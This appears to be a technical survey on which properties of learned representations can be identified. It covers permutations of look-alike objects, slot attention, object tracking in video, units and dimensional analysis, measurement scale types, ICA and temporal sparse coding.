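No other rule for ordering the items avoids this. *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets* (Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas, 2023) proves that every rule for listing two or more items in two or more dimensions is discontinuous at uncountably many sets of items. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) shows that sorting is continuous if each item has only one number. The lower-first code is therefore continuous if it contains only heights, but its axes then mean "lowest" and "highest" rather than "ball A" and "ball B".

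Sorting each coordinate separately is continuous in any number of dimensions, but it can lose the information about which coordinates belong to the same item. Balls at (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same sorted lists as balls at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Zhang and colleagues sort this way after a network has transformed the coordinates, which preserves more of this information. Their autoencoder also stores the sorting order and uses it to undo the sort in the decoder. It reconstructed polygons of up to 128 points almost perfectly.

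Another option is to run a network on several orders of the items and average the outputs. Dym and colleagues prove that a plain average is guaranteed to stay continuous only if it includes all k! orders. With suitable weights, at most (k − 1)d orders are enough if no two items coincide. For ten balls in a plane (k = 10, d = 2), that is 18 orders instead of 3,628,800. Averaging suits quantities that do not depend on the order, such as total energy, but it does not give a separate code for each ball.

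### Experiments with unmarked objects

Jumps are particularly harmful to training methods that compare two images. Mansouri and colleagues started from a method that Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio published in 2022. It uses pairs of images that differ by δ in one property of one object, and trains the encoder f to satisfy f(x′) = f(x) + δ. If the generator is invertible and the changes cover every coordinate, the method recovers the latents up to permutation, rescaling and an offset.

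When objects look alike, the encoder may not keep each one in the same position in the code. For example, suppose two identical balls are side by side at heights 0.40 and 0.45, and the encoder lists the lower one first. Raising the lower ball by 0.10 changes the code from (0.40, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.50), as if both balls had moved by 0.05.

To test the effect of having no natural order, Mansouri and colleagues generated images of two, three or four simple shapes on a white background, with 1,000 training pairs of images for each property under study. In one version of the data, a feature such as colour marked each object's place in the list, while the other version had no such marker. The models received the image pairs but not the true sizes of the changes, so training used a constant instead. The table gives the MCC (the average correlation between learned and true variables, where 1 is perfect)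 when only the objects' positions varied.

| Encoder and data | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, marked objects | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Standard network, unmarked objects | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Object-wise encoder, unmarked objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1/k, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Mansouri and colleagues describe 1/k as the highest correlation a standard network can reach on k unmarked objects. One would expect this value if each axis encoded an object chosen at random for each image. The axis would describe a given object in one image out of k and an unrelated object in the rest, so its correlation with that object would be 1/k.

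Other codes can score higher than 1/k. For two balls at independent heights, spread evenly over the same range, the lower-first code has a correlation of about 0.61 with either ball's height. The limit for independent objects is 1/√k. Given only the image, the best guess for the height of an arbitrarily labelled ball is the average height, and the average of k independent heights has a correlation of 1/√k with each of them. Mansouri and colleagues' results fit this limit. When the objects also varied in colour, size and rotation, the standard network scored 0.58, 0.42 and 0.27 for two, three and four objects. All three scores are above 1/k but below 1/√k, which is 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50.

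The object-wise encoder divides the image into objects and applies the same small network to each one. For each training pair, a matching step compares every object's code before the change with every object's code after it. The step selects the two codes that best fit a single change of size δ. Only these two enter the comparison, so a shift in the order no longer matters. The encoder scored between 0.93 and 0.95 with all five properties varying, and between 0.89 and 0.92 on rendered 3D scenes, where objects could partly hide one another.

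By the argument above, arbitrary labels cannot be recovered from the image, so no function of the image could score 1.00 against them. The scores therefore measure how well the code describes each object after the evaluation has paired codes with objects.

Sharing one network across objects also reduces the amount of data needed. A change in one ball's height helps the network learn to encode every ball's height, so Mansouri and colleagues' theorem requires d kinds of change instead of kd. In their experiment, the reduction was larger than a factor of k. With four objects, 100 training samples were enough for nearly perfect recovery, whereas the standard network needed about 100 times as many, even when the objects were marked.

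Dividing scenes into objects accounts for some of the success by itself. Mansouri and colleagues also trained the object-wise architecture only to reconstruct images and took the main directions of variation in its codes. This scored 1.00 on the positions of the flat shapes without using any image pairs. On 3D scenes with varying positions and colours, it scored about 0.7, while the full method scored 0.99. All these scenes had at most four objects and plain backgrounds.

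### Codes that are sets

The object-wise encoder is a variant of slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. The code consists of K vectors called slots, each of which can describe any object. The slots begin as random draws from a single learned distribution. For each region of the image, the model then computes attention weights that sum to one across the slots, so a region that goes mostly to one slot contributes little to the others. The model updates each slot using the weighted average of the regions' features, with the same update parameters for every slot. Locatello and colleagues repeat the attention and update steps three times.

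Only the random starting values distinguish one slot from another, so permuting those values permutes the final slots in the same way. The decoder draws each slot separately with the same network and blends the pictures, so it produces the same image whatever the order of the slots. For tasks with labelled objects, Locatello and colleagues match predictions to labels before computing the error, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing. The order of the slots may still change suddenly as a scene rotates, but this affects neither the image nor the error.

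They also replaced slot attention with an ordinary network that outputs slots in a fixed order. They scored both by how well the recovered grouping of pixels matched the true objects, where 100 is perfect. On three datasets of simple scenes, slot attention scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5, while the fixed-order network scored 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1. The fixed-order network also lacks the step that divides regions among slots, so the fixed order may not account for the whole difference.

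Later components can easily reintroduce an order, for example by numbering the slots. *OA-WAM* (2026) gives conditions that prevent this in a model for controlling robots. Slots carry no index, share one position code and pass through the same weights, and any reordering also applies to their history. Under these conditions, reordering the object slots reorders the object predictions but leaves the robot's actions unchanged.

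### When slots provably correspond to objects

The symmetry of slot attention does not guarantee that each slot describes exactly one object. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved the first such guarantee for learning without labels. They assume that the generator is invertible and that it has two further properties:

- Compositionality: each pixel depends on at most one object's latents.
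- Irreducibility: the pixels of one object never split into two groups that carry independent information about its latents.

Suppose the encoder is also smooth and invertible, the decoder is compositional, and the latent code has as many dimensions as the true state. Brady and colleagues prove that each learned slot is then an invertible function of exactly one true block. They do not assume that objects are statistically independent, so the result can hold even when cups usually appear on tables.

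The proof works by counting dimensions. Suppose a scene has two objects with three latents each, and the code has six dimensions. Different parts of an object share information, such as the object's position, so describing two parts separately takes more than three numbers in total. An encoder that split an object between two slots would have to store the shared information twice, and six dimensions would not be enough for the whole scene.

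The guarantee covers only whole blocks. Properties within a block may be mixed differently in different slots, so the third axis of one slot need not mean the same as the third axis of another. Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, treats agreement between slots as a separate criterion, called slot symmetry. One way to achieve it is to apply the same encoder to every object, as Mansouri and colleagues do. *LinSlot* (2026) addresses the mixing inside a slot. If each factor follows a mixture of Gaussians and the factors contribute to the slot additively, through piecewise linear functions, they are identifiable up to rescaling, an offset and a permutation that keeps each factor's dimensions together.

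Brady and colleagues' theorem does not apply to look-alike objects, because a generator that ignores the order of its slots is not invertible. They acknowledge this and leave the extension to future work. Their experiments include both data that the theorem covers and data that it doesn't. In the synthetic data, one small network renders each block into its own section of the observation, so a block's place in the list is visible. A single matching of learned to true slots therefore works for the whole dataset. Among 180 models, those that reconstructed the data well and kept the slots' effects on the output separate recovered the true slots, as the theorem predicts.

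Brady and colleagues also use images of two to four coloured shapes in no particular order. They fit a model that predicts the true blocks from the learned slots, choosing the best pairing of slots and blocks separately for each image during fitting. Across slot attention and two other architectures, recovery again tended to improve with better reconstruction and cleaner separation. The slots had more dimensions than the theorem allows, and they contained some information about other objects.

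Dang-Nhu had developed a similar procedure for evaluating slots. It alternates between fitting a predictor and reordering each image's slots to suit it. Scores from per-image matching need a baseline, because the matching uses the true values. Suppose a code consists of two random numbers, and these numbers and the heights of two balls are all independent and evenly spread. Choosing the better pairing in each image still produces a correlation of 1/3.

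In real images, objects reflect and shade one another, so a pixel can depend on several of them. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the strict separation of pixels with the weaker requirement that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. The simplest case is the 2023 condition, under which different objects never affect the same pixel. The second case allows them to affect the same pixel if their contributions add up, and the third allows a limited form of interaction beyond addition. In all three cases, the slots are again recovered up to a permutation and an invertible map within each slot. The proofs still require an invertible generator, so they do not cover look-alike objects.

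### Keeping a slot on one object over time

When processing a video, an encoder can use the slots from one frame as the starting values for the next. Its output then depends on earlier frames as well as the current one, so the rotation argument no longer applies. After the square of balls has turned by 90 degrees, the image is the same as at the start, but each slot can still describe its original ball. The slots can therefore keep the same order for a whole video, although the order may be different in the next video.

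*Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares SlotContrast, which carries slots forward between frames, with a version that analyses each frame separately. On real videos, the two scored nearly the same at grouping pixels within individual frames, at 41.9 and 41.7. Over whole videos, SlotContrast scored 32.1 and the separate-frame version scored 12.1, because the separate-frame version's slots switched objects at random between frames.

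SlotContrast also has a learned predictor for the next frame's slots. When Li and colleagues removed it and copied the previous slots instead, the score was 33.0, so the predictor had contributed nothing measurable. They conclude that keeping track of objects mainly means undoing permutations. Their own method finds the slots in each frame separately and realigns them with the Hungarian algorithm. Copying slots forward also works for encoders trained on still images, and *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses it to keep the order stable while an agent acts.

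Other methods build consistency into training. *Internalizing Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning without Explicit Regularization* (2026) explains that SlotContrast and its successors use a loss that pulls together the codes of the same slot in different frames and pushes different slots apart. An earlier loss is based on the assumption that every part of an object stays visible in the next frame, and it performs badly when objects often hide one another.

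Hidden objects are hard to track because a slot with nothing to describe tends to move to something else. To prevent this, *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) splits each slot into appearance and position. The system treats an object as hidden when the attention its slot receives near the object's last location falls far below its earlier peak. It then freezes the appearance and keeps updating the estimated position until the object reappears. In rendered scenes filmed by a fixed camera, the object returned to its own slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for SlotContrast.

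Frozen appearance does not help distinguish objects that look alike, which leaves only their estimated positions. Sometimes even a perfect record of the visible motion is not enough. Suppose two small identical balls roll behind a screen from opposite sides at the same speed, and a ball emerges on each side. The balls may have passed each other, or they may have collided head-on and bounced back. Balls of equal mass exchange velocities when they collide this way, so the frames that follow are practically the same in both cases.

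## Rescaling: the choice of units

A learner that keeps each ball in its own slot still has to express the ball's position and velocity as numbers. Metres and centimetres describe the motion of a freely moving ball equally well.

### A moving body in two units

Consider a body that moves along a line at constant velocity, and let z = (p, v) be its position and velocity. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the mechanism adds a tenth of the velocity to the position:

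m(p, v) = (p + 0.1v, v)

A body at 2 metres with a velocity of 3 metres per second therefore goes from (2, 3) to (2.3, 3), and in centimetres from (200, 300) to (230, 300). Like the free flight described earlier, this rule is equivariant to the change of units, and the same holds for every constant c:

m(cz) = c m(z)

Ahuja and colleagues use this equation as their example of an equivariance in Newtonian mechanics. By their theorem, a learner that knows m can multiply the true state by any non-zero constant and still predict every frame.

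Both numbers must be rescaled by the same constant. If only the position changes to centimetres, the state is (200, 3) and the rule gives a next position of 200.3, but the correct value is 230. The rule adds a multiple of the velocity to the position, so the two must use the same unit of length.

This step also has symmetries that are not changes of units. For example, adding half the velocity to the position turns (2, 3) into (3.5, 3), which the rule takes to (3.8, 3). The same change also turns the true next state, (2.3, 3), into (3.8, 3). The first number in this code is the position the body will reach in half a second. Any invertible mechanism allows something similar, because five steps followed by one step give the same result as one step followed by five. A learner can therefore, for every frame of the video, return the state five steps later.

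An outside intervention can rule this out, as the heater did for the two rooms. Suppose the learner knows that a motor sometimes raises only the velocity, and knows when it does so but not by how much. Then the only linear maps left are those that multiply both numbers by the same positive constant.

### Shared and separate units

Two bodies that never affect each other can be measured in separate units. Their state has four numbers and two free scale factors, one for each body. If a spring joins them, the force depends on the distance between them, so both positions need the same unit and only one scale factor remains.

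If the two balls in the video never collided, the learner could choose four separate scale factors, because each ball's horizontal and vertical motions would be independent. But collisions depend on the distance between the balls, which combines horizontal and vertical positions, so all eight numbers must share a single factor. This assumes that the learner knows the balls are round but does not know their diameter.

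If nobody recorded the interval between frames, the unit of time is also arbitrary, and the learner can measure velocity in metres per frame. The state (2, 0.3) then goes to (2.3, 0.3) under the rule p + v, which fits the video as well as p + 0.1v did. Position and velocity can now be rescaled by different factors, because velocity involves a unit of time as well as one of length.

*Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to count these factors. It starts from base units, such as the kilogram, metre and second, and allows one positive factor for each. Every quantity has an exponent for each base unit, and these exponents determine how its value changes when the units change. A joule is one kg m²/s², so changing to grams and centimetres multiplies the value of an energy by 1,000 × 100², and 2.9 joules become 2.9 × 10⁷ g cm²/s².

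The number of free factors with distinct effects equals the number of linearly independent exponent lists. Three velocities involve both metres and seconds but have only one independent unit, since any change of metres or seconds multiplies all three by the same factor. The number of quantities minus the number of independent units gives the number of independent unitless combinations. The moving body has three quantities (position, velocity and time step) and two independent units, so it has one such combination. This is the velocity times the time step, divided by the position, which equals 3 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.15 in every system of units.

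Two quantities may have separate units even when physics relates them. In one example, Villar and colleagues measure horizontal distances in metres and volumes of water in litres. A volume is a length cubed, so the two units are formally inconsistent, but this causes no trouble because that problem involves no conversion between distances and volumes.

### Gravity as a ruler

Suppose now that the body moves vertically and gravity slows its rise. With g for the acceleration due to gravity, one step of 0.1 seconds is

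p′ = p + 0.1v − 0.005g  
v′ = v − 0.1g

In metres, g is 9.8, so (2, 3) maps to (2.251, 2.02). A learner that uses centimetres but keeps the number 9.8 would map (200, 300) to (229.951, 299.02). The correct next state is (225.1, 202), so the change of units is no longer a symmetry.

If the learner does not know g, it can use 980 instead of 9.8 and get (225.1, 202) exactly. The law with 980 imitates the law with 9.8, in the sense defined earlier for mechanisms. The video then determines the motion but not the unit of length or the numerical value of g, though knowing either of these would determine the other.

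Engineers use known gravity in this way to recover size from a single camera. Perspective alone is not enough, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. *Metric, inertially aligned monocular state estimation via kinetodynamic priors* (2025) describes a tracking method that finds the scale by including the gravity vector in its model of acceleration. The gravity term stays constant while the measured motion changes with the scale, so only one scale satisfies the equation. *MonoPhysics* (2026) applies a single scale factor to the whole reconstructed scene and fits it through a physics simulation. Changing the factor moves every simulated particle along its line of sight, which leaves the image at that moment unchanged but alters the physics.

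Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video*, used a known length to measure gravity. Their encoder maps each frame to a single number and is trained to make that number obey a chosen type of equation. When they filmed a falling ball from the side and used its diameter to set the unit, they obtained 9.37 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.77. A second set of videos, filmed from above and calibrated with the release height, gave 10.15.

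Some coefficients do not need a ruler. *Physics from Video* (2026), which came before this work, proves that video can determine the coefficients of certain linear laws under suitable conditions on the motion. Wang and colleagues extend the analysis to nonlinear laws. Take a damped spring whose force includes a cubic term:

z″ + δz′ + αz + βz³ = 0

where the primes denote rates of change. If the code is ẑ = λz, multiplying the equation by λ gives

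ẑ″ + δẑ′ + αẑ + (β/λ²)ẑ³ = 0

The damping δ and the linear stiffness α are the same in any unit of length, but β is 10,000 times smaller in centimetres than in metres. How much can be learned about a law's constants without knowing the unit therefore depends on the law.

| Law | Effect of multiplying positions by λ > 0 | What video can determine without a known length |
|---|---|---|
| Free fall, z″ = −g | g becomes λg | The direction of the acceleration |
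| Damped spring, z″ + δz′ + αz = 0 | None | δ and α |
| Spring with a cubic term | β becomes β/λ² | δ, α and the sign of β |
| Pendulum angle, z″ + δz′ + ω² sin z = 0 | The law no longer fits unless λ = 1 | δ and ω |

The pendulum's angle has a built-in unit because the sine function repeats every 2π radians. But the pendulum's frequency ω depends on the ratio of gravity to length, so finding either one from ω requires knowing the other. Using the known value of gravity, Wang and colleagues estimated the length of a real 0.50-metre pendulum as 0.515 metres.

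They also trained 100 models for each of several laws, using simulated videos. The learned cubic coefficients followed the 1/λ² rule across runs, while δ and α hardly changed. Once they allowed for the unit of each code, the median coefficient errors ranged from 0.31% to 2.56%.

### Using a scale that somebody supplies

If every length in the world, including the camera's distance, grows by a factor α and the timing stays the same, a video does not change. All lengths, speeds and accelerations are multiplied by α, as is gravity unless its value is given. Supplying a known length removes this ambiguity only if the model uses it correctly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about sizes, speeds and accelerations in video, each of which supplied a reference such as the diameter of a ball.

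Tan and colleagues multiplied all the physical quantities in each question by the same factor and measured how the answers changed. They summarised the response as a slope, which is 1 if the answer changes in proportion to the quantities and 0 if it doesn't change. For eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median slopes were between 0.69 and 0.94. At a slope of 0.7, multiplying the quantities by ten multiplies the answer by only about five. Accuracy was highest when the objects had their usual sizes, which suggests that the models partly relied on what they had learned about such objects.

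Some questions also stated the camera's distance. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the median slope on these questions was 0.76 when the reference and the distance changed together and 0.14 when only the reference changed. The second figure should not count as a failure to use units, because changing only one length makes the question inconsistent, with no correct answer. A simpler test was to write the same reference in another unit, such as 10 millimetres instead of 1 centimetre. In the two models tested, only 13% to 30% of answers stayed the same, and 40% to 58% changed by more than a factor of two.

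### Direction, origin and curvature

A negative multiplier also reverses the direction of the axis. Multiplying by −1 turns (2, 3) into (−2, −3), and the free-motion rule still correctly predicts (−2.3, −3). In measurement theory, Narens (1981) defines ratio scales with positive multipliers only, so a sign flip is not a change of unit. Linear identifiability results often include both changes of unit and sign flips under "rescaling" because their diagonal matrices may contain negative entries.

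The information that fixes an axis's unit may not fix its direction. A ball's diameter is a length without a direction, so it determines the size of λ but not its sign. Gravity can determine the sign if the learner is given the downward direction. Otherwise, a code with the axis reversed fits a law in which gravity pulls towards larger numbers.

An offset changes the origin. Adding 10 to the position turns (2, 3) into (12, 3), and the rule correctly predicts (12.3, 3). Adding 5 to the velocity fails, because the rule would then predict that the body moves 0.8 metres per step instead of 0.3. So velocity has to be zero when the body is at rest, but position can be measured from any point. This is still true under uniform gravity, which pulls equally hard at every height. A spring fixes the origin for position too, because its force is zero at one position, and an offset would move that position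 away from zero in the code.

Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee of recovery up to order, sign and offset applies when each latent changes at every step by a random amount drawn from a known distribution centred on zero. The distribution belongs to the generalised Laplace family, excluding the Gaussian case. The known distribution of step sizes sets the unit. The sign remains undetermined because positive and negative steps are equally likely, and the offset does because a step depends only on the difference between two values.

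Taking logarithms, like cubing, alters the spacing between values. A body moving at constant velocity passes through 2, 2.3 and 2.6 metres at equal intervals. The natural logarithms are about 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96, so the logarithm appears to slow down. A learner that assumes constant velocity can reject this code. A learner that allows other laws may accept it, because u = log p obeys

u″ = −(u′)²

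The body would then seem to experience a drag proportional to the square of its speed.

Wang and colleagues show when the choice of law prevents such distortions. If the code is f(z), its acceleration is f′(z)z″ + f″(z)(z′)², which contains a squared velocity wherever f is curved. Suppose the true law and the learner's law both contain velocity only to the first power. For any position, combining them gives a quadratic equation in the velocity, in which f″(z) is the coefficient of the squared term. If the videos show the body passing that position at three different velocities, the quadratic has three roots, which is possible only if all its coefficients are zero. So f″(z) = 0 and f is a straight line, and the code differs from the true position only by a multiplier and an offset. The proof assumes that the code depends on position alone, which also excludes the earlier mixture of position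 and velocity.

They tested the role of the motion with simulated videos of a cart on a spring, slowed by air drag that always opposes the motion. When the cart moved in only one direction, the drag could not be distinguished from curvature in the code. The median error in the drag coefficient was 45%, even though the learned positions were accurate to about 1%. With motion in both directions at two speeds, the error in the coefficient fell to 1.3%.

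### Scale types

Psychologists classified these freedoms long before machine learning researchers did. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by classifying scales by how their values can change while still serving the same purpose. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call these changes admissible transformations and describe an absolute scale, such as a count, which allows none.

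| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | Equivalent ambiguity in a learned coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | The number of people in a room | None |
| Ratio | Multiplication by a positive constant | Mass, distance | Unknown unit |
| Interval | Multiplication by a positive constant, then an offset | Temperature in °C, calendar dates | Unknown unit and origin |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Unknown stretching that keeps the order |
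| Nominal | Any one-to-one replacement | Numbers on football shirts | Values that serve only as labels |

The numbers given to the balls are like shirt numbers, since swapping two of them loses no information. The swap changes only the labels, not the values along an axis, so a code can list its items in any order and still represent each item's position on a ratio or interval scale.

Suppes and Zinnes divide the theory of measurement into two problems. The first is to show that numbers can represent the observed relations, such as which of two weights is heavier. The second, which closely resembles identifiability, is to find how any two sets of numbers are related if both represent those relations equally well. A balance fixes the ratio between two masses, but the choice of unit remains, in their words, "empirically arbitrary". In representation learning, the law of motion plays the role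 of the balance.

The law and the learner's knowledge of it therefore determine the scale type. Suppes and Zinnes class distance as a ratio scale and position along a line as an interval scale, and the position of the freely moving body fits the latter. If the body is attached to a spring, its position has a natural zero and is measured on a ratio scale. Known gravity fixes the unit but not the origin, a combination that is not among Stevens's four types.

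Stevens also used scale types to decide which statistics are legitimate. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using his classification to design statistical software, and argue that this use does not account for early criticisms or later developments in data analysis. Their objection is weaker here, because the scale type follows from a proof about a stated law rather than being assigned to the data in advance.

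### Passive symmetries and dimensional analysis

One could object that units are a convention, so no experiment is needed to show that nature doesn't depend on them. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, using the distinction in physics between passive and active symmetries. A passive symmetry comes from a choice in how people describe the world, such as the unit or the direction of an axis, and holds by definition. An active symmetry is an empirical claim about what happens when the world itself changes, so experiments can refute it.

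Passive and active rescaling can both multiply positions and velocities by 100. Passive rescaling rewrites metres as centimetres, and it always works if the constants are converted too, so gravitational acceleration changes from 9.8 to 980. Active rescaling makes the actual motion 100 times larger while gravity keeps its strength. Free motion has this active symmetry, but falling does not, because a body dropped from 100 times the height takes ten times as long to land, and the symmetry would require it to land in the same time. The equation m(cz) = c m(z) with a fixed m describes an active symmetry. A learner that can adjust the constants also has the passive symmetry, so it cannot determine the unit even when the active symmetry fails.

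Passive symmetry can also reveal something about the law. Suppose that the time T a body takes to fall depends only on its mass, the height h and gravity g. The only combination of these with units of time is √(h/g), so

T = k √(h/g)

for some pure number k. Villar, Hogg and colleagues obtain this result without any data, and it shows that the mass cannot matter. (The value of k, which is √2, comes from solving the equation of motion.) The argument fails if the list of quantities is incomplete, for example if air resistance is important.

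Suppose a learner knows that g is 9.8 m/s² but does not know the frame rate. By the formula, a fall of 4.9 metres takes 1 second and a fall of 19.6 metres takes 2 seconds. At half speed, a film of the first fall matches a film of the second except for the size of the scene. Knowing g therefore relates the units of length and time but fixes neither. In Villar, Hogg and colleagues' terms, holding a constant fixed leaves only the symmetries that do not change it.

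Building the passive symmetry into a model can help it generalise. In *Dimensionless machine learning*, the inputs are combinations without units, and the model restores the units at the end. This also avoids a problem with functions such as the logarithm. Changing metres to centimetres adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the natural logarithm of a length, so the result depends on the unit unless the input is a ratio of two lengths.

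In the 2022 experiments, researchers compared a model with dimensionless inputs to an ordinary model on a double pendulum made of springs. On test data like the training data, the ordinary model had a slightly lower average error, 0.0055 against 0.0061. The researchers then multiplied every quantity involving mass by a common random factor between 3 and 7, as a change in the unit of mass would do. The ordinary model's error rose to 0.37, while the other model's error was 0.009.

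A missing constant can prevent a model restricted to functions with correct units from fitting the data. Villar, Hogg and colleagues trained such a model to predict the intensity of radiation from a hot body but left out Planck's constant, so no function with the correct units could fit. When the model was allowed to learn an extra constant, it found one whose units and approximate size matched a combination of Planck's constant, the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant. In another experiment, a model of the double pendulum learned an unknown vector that pointed within 0.00016 radians of the true direction of gravity. Both models received measurements in known units. A model that has to find its own latent variables in a video can also detect that a constant for gravity is missing, but the value it learns will be in the arbitrary units of its code.

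## When permutation and rescaling are the only freedom left

As the two-room example showed, even a fully known mechanism can allow mixtures of the latents. To exclude these mixtures, a learner needs an assumption that the true latents satisfy and the mixtures violate. The oldest such assumption is that the latents are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

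### Independent component analysis

Suppose two microphones record two people talking at once. ICA models the recordings as x = As, where s contains the independent sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. For example, let

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂  
x₂ = s₁ + 3s₂

When s = (4, 1), the microphones record (9, 7). Each source contributes its value times its column of A, so the first speaker contributes 4 × (2, 1) = (8, 4). But 40 × (0.2, 0.1) is also (8, 4), and the sum is the same whichever speaker comes first. In general, for any permutation matrix P and invertible diagonal matrix D,

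x = As = (A(PD)⁻¹)(PDs)

The entries of PDs are still independent, so this second factorisation satisfies the model just as the first does. We therefore cannot tell from any recording how loud each speaker was or which one to list first.

If every source has a mean of zero and a variance of one, its scale is fixed except for the sign, and the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. Replacing A with AQᵀ, where Q is a rotation, leaves this matrix unchanged, so correlations alone cannot distinguish the sources s from the rotated sources Qs. Whether anything else can distinguish them depends on the distribution of the sources.

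### Gaussian and uniform sources turned by 45 degrees

A turn of 45 degrees replaces the sources with

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2  
y₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

If both sources are Gaussian, their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). This density depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves, so y₁ and y₂ are again independent Gaussians with unit variance. Because this holds for every angle, no test on the recordings can recover the original sources.

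Now let both sources be uniform between −√3 and √3, which also gives unit variance. The points (s₁, s₂) fill a square, and the turn makes it a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. When y₁ reaches its maximum of about 2.45, both sources are at their maximum, so y₂ must be 0. When y₁ is 0, y₂ can be anywhere between −2.45 and 2.45.

This dependence appears in the squares of the new coordinates. If the two sources have the same distribution, the covariance of y₁² and y₂² is (E[s⁴] − 3)/2, where E[s⁴] is the average fourth power of a source.

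| Distribution of both sources | E[s⁴] | Covariance of y₁² and y₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with heavy tails) | 6 | 1.5 |

A turn of 90 degrees maps the square onto itself. It gives (s₂, −s₁), which is only a signed permutation.

Comon proved in 1994 that non-Gaussian sources generally behave like the uniform ones. For two sources with smooth, positive densities, the argument is short. Let y₁ = cs₁ + ds₂ and y₂ = −ds₁ + cs₂ be a rotation of the sources. If y₁ and y₂ are independent too, the joint density factorises in both coordinate systems, so

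log p₁(s₁) + log p₂(s₂) = log q₁(y₁) + log q₂(y₂)

Differentiate once with respect to s₁ and once with respect to s₂. The left side becomes zero, because each term contains only one of the variables. The right side becomes

cd [(log q₁)″(y₁) − (log q₂)″(y₂)]

If the rotation mixes the sources, c and d are both non-zero, so the two second derivatives must be equal for every pair of values y₁ and y₂. This is possible only if both are constant, and a density whose logarithm has a constant second derivative is Gaussian. The two mixtures can therefore be independent only if the sources are Gaussian.

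ICA still works with one Gaussian source, because only two or more Gaussian sources can be rotated into each other without detection. If two of ten sources are Gaussian, those two remain mixed, but the learner can still recover the other eight.

### Why independence is not enough for nonlinear mixing

Images depend nonlinearly on object positions, so a learner may need to allow any invertible generator. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence no longer determines the sources in that case, even if they are not Gaussian.

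Suppose two independent sources are each uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each one to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert each result back to a uniform variable. The point (0.9, 0.6) becomes (1.28, 0.25), then (1.09, −0.73), and finally (0.86, 0.23). The new variables are also uniform and independent, but each depends on both sources. A flexible generator can undo this procedure before producing the image, so both pairs fit the same data.

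An even simpler construction works for any continuous data. One source is the first observed variable, such as the brightness of one pixel. The other is the percentile of the second variable among all observations with the same value of the first. The two are always independent and together determine both observed variables, even though the first source is just an observed variable relabeled.

The impossibility result applies to independent samples, such as unrelated photographs or video frames in shuffled order. Many early studies of disentanglement trained models on such data. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott et al., 2020) reports that a large 2018 comparison found little difference between these models under controlled conditions. The paper uses pairs of neighbouring video frames instead of independent samples.

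### Small steps and occasional jumps

Klindt, Schott and colleagues measured how the position and size of objects change from frame to frame, using more than 300,000 transitions in YouTube videos and driving footage. Most changes were tiny and a few were large. A generalised Laplace distribution describes this pattern. Its density for a change Δ in one latent is proportional to

exp(−λ|Δ|^α)

An exponent α of 2 gives a Gaussian, 1 gives a Laplace distribution, and smaller values give a sharper peak and heavier tails. The best fit to the videos was an α of about 0.5.

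Their method, SlowVAE, assumes that the latents change independently of one another and that the initial state is a standard Gaussian. Their theorem shows that the latents are recovered up to a permutation and sign flips if λ and α are known, α is below 2, and the learned model reproduces the distribution of frame pairs exactly. The generator can be nonlinear, provided it is invertible and differentiable almost everywhere.

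Let h be the map from the true latents to the learned ones. Both must have the same distribution for single states and for pairs, and comparing the densities gives

λ(Σ|zᵢ′ − zᵢ|^α − Σ|hᵢ(z′) − hᵢ(z)|^α) = ½(‖z′‖² − ‖h(z′)‖²)

Here z and z′ are successive states, and the double bars denote ordinary length. If z′ = z, the left side is zero, so h preserves the length of every state. The right side is then always zero, so h also preserves the sum Σ|Δᵢ|^α for every step. Klindt and colleagues conclude that h is linear by the Mazur–Ulam theorem, which concerns maps that preserve distances.

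That theorem requires a norm, which an exponent below 1, like the one that best fit the videos, does not provide. If h is smooth, the proof can be finished another way. At each point, the derivative of h must preserve both volume and Σ|Δᵢ|^α, so it must be a signed permutation. Because the derivative is continuous, it cannot jump from one signed permutation to another, so it is the same everywhere.

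To see why a rotation fails, take a step of length 1 along one axis. After a turn of 45 degrees, the step is 0.71 long in each of two coordinates. Its sum Σ|Δᵢ|^α was 1 before the turn, and afterwards it depends on the exponent:

| Exponent α | Σ\|Δᵢ\|^α after the turn |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 |

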